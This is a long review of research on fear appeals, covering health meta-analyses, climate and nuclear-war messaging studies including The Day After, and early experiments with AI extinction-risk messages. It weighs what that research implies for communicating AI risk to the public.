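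#### More fear, or just enough?

Only 21 samples allowed a fair test of Janis's curve. The difference in effect between high and moderate fear was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither increases nor reduces its effect.

That reading is reasonable, but the data are barely enough to test it. One sample, of 59 people who had already been vaccinated, has an effect of −2.58. Including it lowers the simple average from about 0.06 across the other 20 samples to about −0.06. In another experiment, the more frightening message did better by 1.06 among people who had heard that the remedy was weak, the reverse of what Witte's model predicts.

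### Did any of them backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. They mean that no group of samples they compared had an average effect significantly below zero. Some individual experiments did backfire. In a 1977 dieting study, compliance was 0.99 lower than in the comparison group among people who had seen the frightening message once, and 1.23 lower among those who had seen it several times.

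If the true effects of different messages on different audiences follow a bell curve around 0.29, the published figures imply a standard deviation of a little under 0.5, and roughly a quarter of the effects are negative. Differences in how researchers ran their experiments must account for some of that spread. Still, a sizeable minority of warnings could make matters worse even though the average effect is positive, and no one has a reliable way to predict which ones.

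Messages that mention death are especially relevant because an extinction warning can hardly avoid doing so. The word "death" appeared in the messages shown to 89 of the 248 samples. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without the word. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the team did not count the effects as different. The usual test is less strict and would give a p-value of about 0.02. When researchers waited more than two weeks to measure the outcome, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46 respectively, but these estimates are much too uncertain to tell apart.

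The lowest average for any group, −0.11, came from messages that combined a mention of death with a request to give up something that supports people's self-esteem, such as tanning or fast driving. This result is based on 18 samples, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. If it isn't, AI researchers who are proud of their work may be the people most likely to react badly to an extinction warning that includes a request to stop that work.

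### Which efficacy statement matters?

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as having an efficacy statement if it said that the recommended action works, that the reader can do it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín treated these two claims separately. They left out attitudes and kept only experiments that measured intentions or behaviour, which gave them 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Their overall effect of 0.31 does not independently confirm the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, because most of the experiments came from that earlier meta-analysis, which Albarracín had also worked on.

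Fear appeals that told people the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't say whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the action (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference. The effect was 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without one.

Bigsby and Albarracín then analysed the 19 comparisons in which researchers varied efficacy information within one experiment. Among people who saw a frightening message, adding positive efficacy information improved intentions and behaviour by 0.79. The improvement was 0.73 when the added information covered only response efficacy and 0.81 when it covered self-efficacy as well, a difference that chance could easily explain.

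The case for response efficacy is stronger than the case against self-efficacy. Only one of the 84 manuscripts analyzed described an experiment that varied self-efficacy information by itself, and that experiment, on exercise, had 40 people in each comparison. In the earlier synthesis, the experiment's effects were 1.42 with no efficacy message, −0.11 with a self-efficacy message, 0.75 with a response-efficacy message and 1.22 with both. No theory predicts that pattern, and with groups so small it is probably mostly noise. People may also have already known that they could use a condom or visit a clinic, in which case telling them so would change little.

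Some messages in the synthesis cast doubt on the remedy, such as one warning readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. Fear appeals of this kind still had a positive effect of 0.23 across 17 comparisons, although Witte's model predicts avoidance. Bigsby and Albarracín treat the result with caution because there were so few comparisons. Telling people that condoms sometimes fail is also very different from telling them that nothing can stop a catastrophe.

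### The Maastricht objection

A group of psychologists centred on Maastricht University thinks that most of these experiments cannot answer the question. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently, in every combination, and measured behaviour. Raising the threat had an effect size of 0.31 on behaviour when efficacy was high, and raising efficacy had an effect size of 0.71 when the threat was high. Raising the threat did not help when efficacy was low, and *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012) reports that its effect was negative, though just short of statistical significance.

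Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only if pilot studies show that their campaign raises efficacy. In a later paper, *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) went further and argued that confronting people with the harm they are doing themselves changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". The people campaigns most need to reach often have low efficacy, and people with low efficacy react defensively.

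The group also offers an explanation for why frightening campaigns remain popular. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes two earlier experiments with distressing booklets. Smokers who saw pictures of diseased organs rated their own risk lower than smokers who saw milder pictures. Drinkers reacted similarly, but the effect was clear only in those who were prone to denial and had more problems with alcohol. When 93 students tried to guess these results, they predicted the opposite. A week after learning the real outcomes, they still expected a frightening booklet to work. The paper says the lesson had very little effect, but this understates one result. For alcohol, students' estimates of how well the target audience would rate the booklets fell by about 0.44 (p = 0.061). Even so, an advocate's feeling that a frightening message will work is poor evidence that it will.

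#### The replies

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published commentaries on the 2017 paper. In one of them, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) summarizes the Maastricht argument as saying that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Malouff accepts that experiments are valuable, so the dispute is partly about whether other kinds of evidence should also count.

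Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) respond in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* by citing studies in which pictorial warnings reduced smoking itself. If smokers do doubt that they can quit, this is a serious counterexample, because it means that a threat can work even when efficacy is low. But cigarette packets are an unusual medium in that smokers see the warning many times a day, as they light up. The picture may work by disgusting them or by reminding them of a plan they already had.

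#### Why the two sides reach different answers

The two meta-analyses compare different groups. Tannenbaum et al. mostly tested whether a frightening message persuades people more than a milder one or none. Peters et al. tested what the threat adds when efficacy is held constant. A campaign could do well in the first comparison because its advice is useful, yet show no effect in the second because the fear adds nothing.

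Low efficacy also means different things in Tannenbaum's synthesis and the Maastricht argument. In Tannenbaum's synthesis, people in 154 samples saw a message with no efficacy statement, but many of them surely had a sense of efficacy already. Someone who reads a leaflet about tetanus does not need to be told that vaccines work. The average of 0.21 for these samples therefore shows that a fear appeal can work without an explicit efficacy statement. It provides little evidence about people who believe that nothing will help, who are the subject of the Maastricht argument.

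Experiments that ran a fear appeal both with and without efficacy information come closer to testing that argument. These are some of the pairs in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data:

| Subject | Effect with low or no efficacy information | Effect with high efficacy information | People in each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 | 22 |
| Quitting smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 | about 280 |
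| Preventing HIV | −0.19 | 0.76 | 30 |
| Tetanus vaccination | 0.59 | 0.52 | about 45 |
| Exercise | 1.42 | 1.22 | 40 |

The smoking experiment, by far the largest of the five, partly supports the Maastricht group's view. The threat greatly strengthened smokers' intentions when it came with efficacy information. Without that information it had no effect, but it did not backfire. In the tetanus and exercise experiments, the threat worked without efficacy information, perhaps because people already believed in the remedy.

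The choice of outcome also matters. Peters's team accepted only behaviour, while Tannenbaum's team averaged it with attitudes and intentions. The restriction by Peters's team is reasonable, because people often fail to act on their intentions. But "behaviour" is also a loose category, which for Tannenbaum's team included both medical records and people's own answers when asked whether a message had led them to seek help.

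Peters's team included only studies with the right design, which left six, too few to tell whether a threat does harm or has no effect. Peters's and Tannenbaum's teams mostly agree on the rest. The effect of 0.31 that Peters's team found under high efficacy is close to Tannenbaum's overall average, and both teams would add efficacy information to any warning. For audiences that feel helpless, the evidence favours the view that fear alone achieves little, but it does not establish that fear alone does harm.

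### Publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so a meta-analysis of published studies can make an effect look larger than it is. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked for this by testing whether less precise studies reported larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when they found large effects. They found almost no correlation (−0.02). The average effect was also no lower in dissertations, theses and conference papers (0.32) than in journal articles (0.28).

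These checks test for bias but do not correct for it. Bigsby and Albarracín used a selection model, which estimates how much less likely a study is to appear when its p-value is high, then gives more weight to the kinds of study that are probably missing. They found no sign of bias with cutoffs at p-values of 0.05 and 0.025. They found some with a cutoff at 0.005, but the corrected average was still between 0.24 and 0.25, compared with 0.25 before correction. As the previous section described, findings on death reminders held up far less well under similar analysis.

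So the small average effect is probably real. The claims about efficacy are less certain. The Maastricht result rests on six studies, too few for tests of this kind to be very informative, and the figure of 0.79 for adding efficacy information comes from 19 comparisons, many of them small. A selection model also can't detect bias within an experiment. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may unintentionally write a more persuasive message for the frightened group than for the others.

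Research since then has concentrated on vaccines. Of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, 42 appeared between 2020 and 2024. Besides the effects on attitudes and intentions mentioned earlier, fear appeals generally made people more likely to look for information and recommend vaccination to others. The second effect is relevant to AI because much of what an ordinary supporter can do is persuade other people. However, the review does not provide the missing evidence about behaviour, and a vaccine is about as clear a remedy as any campaign could offer.

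### From personal health to AI

About four-fifths of Tannenbaum's samples involved dangers to health. The other 43 had an average effect of 0.31, so fear appeals can also work on other topics. The effect appears weaker for shared dangers, averaging 0.24 in 13 samples about the environment or society. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded attitudes as an outcome, found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages, across 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is consistent with these messages changing people's opinions more than their plans.

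The experiments also differ from a public campaign in their participants and timing. The average effect was 0.34 among university students but 0.14 in samples of the general population. By the conversion used earlier, an effect of 0.14 means that a random person who saw the message has a 54% chance of scoring higher than one who didn't. Where the timing is known, about 80% of samples answered on the day they saw the message. People who follow AI have been hearing extinction warnings for years, and these experiments can't show whether such repeated exposure strengthens or weakens their resolve.

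One study from 1974 suggests that warnings work better when the danger is new. Researchers showed people frightening messages about marijuana and about a drug that did not exist. The marijuana message had an effect of −0.05 on people who didn't use it and −0.17 on people who did, while the message about the fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. Nobody had opinions or habits to defend about the fictional drug. If the same applies to AI, warnings will become less effective as people come to rely on the technology.

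It may also matter who is in danger. In a 1965 experiment, messages described a threat to the listener, the listener's family or the nation, and the effects on attitudes were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. This is weak evidence because each comparison included at most 28 people, and an extinction warning describes a threat to all three at once. Hardly anyone has followed up the question, and Tannenbaum and colleagues list messages about close relatives and partners among the topics that still need research.

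None of the pooled outcomes measures fatalism as defined here. A person could become more worried about a danger, express a stronger intention to act, and still doubt that acting will change what happens.

The best-supported addition to a fear appeal in this literature is a believable statement that the recommended action works. It is also the hardest part of a health appeal to carry over honestly to AI. Health campaigners can cite trials of a vaccine or studies of condoms, and readers can get vaccinated or use condoms without waiting for anyone else. Advocates of an AI treaty have no trial to cite, and reasonable people disagree about whether governments would sign such a treaty or obey it.

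## Experiments and panel studies on climate change and nuclear war

Most of the fear appeals covered by meta-analyses warn people about something they can avoid by themselves. Climate change and nuclear war are more like AI risk because each could harm nearly everyone, prevention depends mainly on governments, and one person's effort does almost nothing for their own safety.

Climate change and nuclear war also differ from AI in ways that limit the comparison. Many people have lived through heatwaves and floods that scientists link to warming, and in the 1980s people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. No AI system has caused a comparable disaster, so a warning about AI has to convince people that the danger is possible before it can frighten them. Climate scientists almost all agree that humans are warming the planet, while AI researchers disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility.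 People who worry about AI also agree less about the remedy. Some want to halt it, some want to regulate it, and others want to make sure a careful company builds it first, whereas people who worry about the climate mostly want to burn less fossil fuel, and most Americans in the 1980s supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

### Do dire messages make people doubt climate change?

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) is one of the most cited arguments against frightening people about the climate. It reports two studies of how people react to pictures and other symbols of climate change. Frightening images got people's attention but were generally poor at getting them personally engaged. The studies measured how engaged people felt, so they are weak evidence about policy support or behaviour. The finding about attention probably carries over to AI. It is harder to say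 whether the finding about engagement does, because the alternative to a frightening picture of climate change is often a picture of a familiar local place, and AI catastrophe has no obvious equivalent.

*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) argued that dire messages can make people stop believing in the danger. Many people think of the world as just, orderly and stable. A catastrophe that would hurt innocent people conflicts with that belief, and people can keep the belief by denying the catastrophe.

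In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows* reports that students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became more open to believing in it.

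The second experiment had only 45 participants. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the others unscrambled ones that suggested the opposite. After watching frightening videos about global warming, the first group was 29% more sceptical. But both groups saw the same videos, so the experiment tested the effect of believing in a just world, not of a dire message.

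The direct evidence that apocalyptic endings backfire therefore comes from 97 students. Split into two groups, a sample of that size gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about d = 0.57, roughly twice the average effect of a fear appeal. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), the original researchers called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. They also restated the finding more precisely, saying that among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message increased scepticism if the problem seemed unsolvable and reduced it if the problem seemed solvable. So even if the original result is correct, it supports adding a remedy to the message rather than leaving out the danger.

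Evidence that dire messages help has also been fragile. In 2018, Chris Skurka and three colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect.

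Well-known climate messages may be less persuasive than their reputation suggests. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) ran five replications of three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically significant effects.

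Stronger language may also add little once people know about a danger. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The first message reduced misperceptions about what scientists think (d = 0.47) and slightly increased belief in climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10), but it didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis made no difference. Advocates of AI safety can't use the more effective statement, the one about the cause, because there is no comparable consensus on AI risk to report.

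### The 63-country test

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on the question. It tested 11 ways of motivating people to act on climate change, all proposed by behavioural scientists, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of the 11, except those in the control group, who read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

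One of the 11 aimed to produce negative emotions with what the researchers called a "doom and gloom" style. It told readers that if they were mainly worried about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The wording closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 magazine article by David Wallace-Wells that started a public argument about whether such writing paralyses people. Participants rated feelings such as fear, helplessness and hope before and after reading.

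The researchers then measured four outcomes, which correspond fairly well to the rungs of the ladder described earlier.

| Outcome | How the team measured it | Most effective approach | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Four statements, rated 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer (+2.3 points) | Between no change and +2.3 points |
| Policy support | Nine policies, rated 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to a future adult (+2.6 points) | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
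| Willingness to share information | Yes or no | The doom message (+12.1%) | +12.1% |
| Effort | Pages of a tedious task, 0 to 8 | None | Fewer pages |

For the last outcome, participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed, and people could stop whenever they liked. About half finished all eight pages.

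The doom message therefore increased willingness to share the most but reduced effort on the tree-planting task. Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that each side of the debate over frightening messages is right, but about different outcomes. They suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, a kind of learned helplessness.

The data give no reason to prefer that explanation to more ordinary ones. Three other approaches also reduced tree planting, and two of them were not especially frightening: inviting people to work together, and asking them to write to a child who would read the letter as an adult. The four approaches that reduced planting were also the four that took the most time. The tree-planting task always came last, so people who had already spent several minutes reading or writing may have been tired of the study. When the team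 adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the 11 approaches, not including the doom message, now appeared to increase tree planting.

The team also considered whether people who had agreed to share information felt they had already done their part. They thought this unlikely because participants who were willing to share also planted more trees. That correlation is weak evidence, though, because committed people would do more of both even if sharing made them slightly less inclined to plant.

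The sharing question asked participants whether they would post a tip that eating less meat and dairy is "an easy way to fight #ClimateChange", not whether they would share the frightening text itself. The doom message made people more willing to post the tip, which is evidence against the idea that it left them feeling hopeless. However, participants only stated an intention to post, and the analysis left out the third of them who did not use social media.

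#### Who reacted badly?

Average belief in climate change was 85.7 out of 100, so most participants already accepted the danger. The doom message reduced support for climate policy among those who scored 65 or below, but it increased willingness to share even among people who generally didn't believe in climate change.

This may be the most important result for AI, since many people who hear an extinction warning do not yet accept its premise. But low belief in climate change often goes with a political identity and years of hearing the arguments. Someone who is unsure about AI may have no position to defend, and might react more like a newcomer to the subject than like a climate sceptic. The researchers measured belief only after the message, so they had to estimate what each person had believed beforehand.

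One of the 11 approaches, close to the opposite of a doom message, told people that there was still time and gave examples of collective action that had worked, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer. It increased belief in climate change among people who doubted it, and policy support among those with moderate to high belief, but it did not increase tree planting. An honest version for AI would have to use examples of success from other fields, such as arms control, and readers could reasonably doubt that they apply.

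In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for the American participants. Academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Intuition was similarly unreliable for the distressing health booklets described earlier.

#### Follow-ups in 2025

Later experiments suggest that messages can increase effort in some conditions. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, published in November 2025, used the same tree-planting task and found that making climate change feel closer increased people's motivation to make an effort. A similar approach had reduced tree planting in the 63-country test. The difference is another reason not to treat the earlier drop as evidence of despair.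 The 63-country test used descriptions of recent disasters in the participant's own region, and AI safety advocates have few comparable disasters to describe.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (May 2025) compared many strategies and found several that worked, but telling people about their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely promote, did not. Loh and Ren warned that the same strategies might backfire among people who deny climate change. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) stresses that the results apply to people who already believe in climate change.

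### Bad news and hopeless news

Climate experiments suggest that the effect of a pessimistic message depends on whether it is pessimistic about how bad things are or about whether anyone can change them.

In 2016 the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested the common advice to give people hope. Some participants read that the world was making progress in reducing carbon emissions, and others read a more pessimistic account. The good news weakened people's motivation to act on climate change, largely because it made them less distressed. Brandi Morris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 by varying the endings of climate appeals. Pessimistic endings made people see more risk in all three of their experiments. In the third, pessimistic endings also strengthened people's belief that their actions could help, the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism led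 to despair.

In 2017, Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum tested something closer to fatalism. They gave people information about climate change and varied whether it said that individual actions, such as turning down the heating, make a difference. People who read that their behaviour had no meaningful effect had weaker intentions to save energy. In another experiment, people given that message reported using more energy a week later.

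Hornsey and Fielding's pessimistic message gave people a higher p, the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and motivated them more than good news did. Salomon and colleagues told people that their own behaviour would make no difference (p = q, in the terms used earlier), which demotivated them. This suggests that a warning such as "AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop it" would affect people differently from "it is too late to stop AI". But participants in these climate experiments already knew roughly what reducing emissions involves. With AI, a reader who hears only that it will probably kill everyone might decide for themselves whether anything can stop it.

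The demotivating message was also roughly true, since one household's heating has almost no effect on the climate. Advocates therefore have an honest reason to stress collective efficacy instead.

### Climate anxiety and climate fatalism

Surveys can show whether people who are frightened of climate change do more or less about it than others. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. The second figure may overstate fatalism, because someone could agree that humanity is doomed and mean only that things look very bad.

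Charles Ogunbode and colleagues measured climate anxiety and action in 2022 among 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries, but they generally did as much as others or more. They reported more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries and more activism, which is closer to what AI campaigners ask for, in 12.

Jennifer Marlon and colleagues used American surveys in 2019 to separate two kinds of doubt about climate change, which match the distinction between pessimism and fatalism almost exactly. People who doubted that humanity would do enough tended to support climate policy more and to be more politically engaged. People who thought that humans could not affect the problem tended to do less.

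None of these surveys establishes cause and effect. Activists read a lot about climate change, which may make them anxious, and people who dislike climate policy may find it convenient to believe that nothing can work. If their fatalism began as an excuse, gentler language from advocates would not end it.

Some people may also turn away because they are bored rather than afraid. *Climate change boredom*, a survey study published in May 2026, found that people who believed more strongly in climate change were less bored by it and had stronger intentions to act. People who tune out repeated AI warnings could likewise be unconvinced rather than overwhelmed.

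### Why most people did nothing about nuclear war

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans in the early 1980s typically imagined nuclear war as complete destruction and did not expect to survive it. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

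Yet people seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing" about it. Most did not write to politicians, join organisations, give money or sign petitions, even though 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. For years, perceived risk and support for policy were both high, but people took almost no action.

Many activists and psychiatrists thought people were suppressing a terror of nuclear war that was too great to face, and called this psychic numbing. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) blamed activists for making the numbing worse with "bombing run" tactics, and recommended appeals to anger, love, hope and action instead. If this is right, extinction warnings about AI could numb people in the same way.

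*People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1987) questioned whether the deep fear of nuclear war that some therapists found in their patients was common among the public. Those patients were not typical, and nobody had yet carried out in-depth interviews with a representative sample. Fiske suggested that alarmed researchers might assume everyone else was alarmed too. Fiske also warned against assuming that nuclear war should be different from other political issues. Most people do very little about any political issue beyond voting, and there was no evidence that they expected their actions to affect nuclear policy. If they were right not to expect this, their inaction was reasonable.

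Fiske's explanation is simpler, and it applies to AI better than most of the research on climate change or nuclear war because it depends on how people treat politics in general. It means low turnout at an AI protest is not evidence that warnings have made people fatalistic. The right comparison is with turnout for other causes, or with what the same people would have done without the warning.

Some people were fatalistic about nuclear war, but they were not necessarily too afraid to act. One survey that Fiske reviews identified "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and could not be prevented, and believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. People who favoured disarmament thought and worried most about nuclear war.

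#### What marked out the activists

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. Fiske's summary of their findings shows how two groups that take the same danger seriously can act in opposite ways:

| | Is nuclear war preventable? | Is it survivable? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Political action |
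| Survivalists | No | Yes | Private preparation |

The survivalists were fatalistic about the war but not about their own survival. They considered nuclear war likely and said they weren't worried about it. Survivalism makes little sense as a response to extinction, but someone who thinks an AI catastrophe can't be stopped has other private options, such as spending more time with family.

Across the studies Fiske reviewed, activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens working together could help prevent it. They also had family and friends who supported their activism. Their opinions on nuclear weapons were only somewhat stronger than average. Some studies found that they were more anxious and angrier than other people but less hopeless.

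Activism could have produced some of these traits. Someone who joins a group makes friends who approve of activism, thinks about the subject more and hears about the group's successes. Still, the research on collective action described earlier would predict this combination of fear, anger and belief in collective efficacy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that frightened people do not act.

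One experiment from the period did vary fear. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that arousing fear increased antinuclear activism among women and reduced it among men. Denial and a sense of power over political events both directly affected intentions to act. A single dissertation is weak evidence, but the difference between women and men is in the same direction as in Tannenbaum and colleagues' synthesis, and nuclear war is much closer to AI risk than breast cancer or dangerous driving is. The experiment would be worth repeating with a warning about AI.

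### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and the misery of the survivors. One count put the audience at more than 80 million, and *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012) puts it at about 100 million. More researchers had questionnaires ready for this broadcast than for any other catastrophic message.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not change views on arms or nuclear war or mobilise a new movement. The only surprise was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, which may be partly because his Secretary of State,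 George Shultz, appeared on ABC immediately after the film to defend the government's policy.

The other studies, which Fiske reviewed, similarly found no effect on policy preferences in samples that ranged from single classrooms to the whole country. One reason is that support for a mutual freeze was already high. Another is that the film did not discuss policy or suggest that political action could work, so in Witte's terms it presented a threat without an efficacy message.

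The film made people think more about nuclear war for a few weeks, and it made their expectations of life after an attack even bleaker. People who had not watched it also thought more about nuclear war, so much of the effect probably came from the publicity. Some people called a toll-free antinuclear number or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information. There was no large increase in letters to Congress or the White House.

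#### Less hopeful but more willing

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) is the most interesting of these studies for the argument about fatalism. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people felt more passive about nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and had less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to do something, especially if they had watched the film.

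Those who worry about fatalism can cite the loss of efficacy, and those who want to speak bluntly can cite the stronger intentions. The combination is hard to explain with Witte's model, which predicts that people become less willing to act when their sense of threat rises and their sense of efficacy falls. Perhaps people decided that they ought to do something without expecting it to work. Such intentions may fade once acting on them becomes inconvenient, and the absence of letters to Congress suggests that few led to anything that took much effort.

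The finding about efficacy is also less certain than it seems. Fiske, who had access to earlier reports from the same researchers as well as other studies, wrote that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. Schofield and Pavelchak also had no comparison group that had missed both the film and its publicity, so they could not separate the film's effects from those of other news. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms control talks in Geneva, which could have made people feel less able to prevent a war.

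Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* appeared, so the film did not create the fear it is famous for. Powell also draws on research by Gregory Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who distinguished concern about nuclear war from despair about it. Most surveys of the film's effects did not make this distinction.

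*The Day After* most affected the images and worries of less informed viewers. The public knows less about AI risk than Americans knew about nuclear weapons, so a film or book about AI catastrophe might change more minds than *The Day After* did. The brief rise in attention and the lack of political action are more likely to recur, because they are typical of single media events on any subject.

#### One viewer in the White House

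Surveys of ordinary viewers don't measure the film's effect on the few people who make policy. Reagan saw it at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union.

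It is unclear how much the film contributed to that reversal, because the Soviet Union also shot down a Korean airliner that autumn and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. In the diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, Reagan wrote that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". This does not read like a change of mind, and it could justify either more weapons or negotiation. AI executives who accept an extinction warning face a similar choice, and some, as Oliver noted, argue for racing ahead of China.

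## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Since 2023, researchers have tested messages about AI risk directly, though far less often than health or climate messages. Most of these tests recorded what people thought a few minutes after reading a message. The most informative tests assigned people to messages at random and compared them with people who had seen no message.

### Fear, hope and a pause in AI development

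For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

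Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The fear article increased the share of people who gave existential risk a 7 from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who gave it a 1 to a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect. Some may have been starting to reject the message, but not enough to cancel out the increase in ratings caused by fear.

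Roniger's results on policy support varied by policy. Readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, although the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hope article increased support partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. Feeling hopeful does not seem to have been the reason. Across the sample, people who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation.

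The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Participants who felt more fearful tended to support a pause more, and those who felt more hopeful tended to support it less. Hornsey and Fielding's good news about carbon emissions had a similar effect. Someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want a pause.

Roniger also asked whether people intended to look for more information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Readers of the fear article and readers of the hope article both had slightly stronger intentions to do so than the control group. The fear article offered no remedy, so this is some evidence against the view that warnings without one make people turn away. Looking for more information is the opposite of defensive avoidance. However, some readers may have felt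 helpless and wanted to hear no more, which the average would not show, and talking about AI is much easier than campaigning.

The details warrant caution. Roniger wrote one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results, and Roniger acknowledges having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Participants were also randomly assigned to articles but not to feelings, so people who are easily frightened may favour a pause for reasons other than fear.

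### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics of extinction warnings worry less about despair than about distraction from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

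Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI's existential risks, one only about its immediate harms and one only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So people did not, on average, find the larger threat less believable, contrary to what Higbee's theory would suggest.

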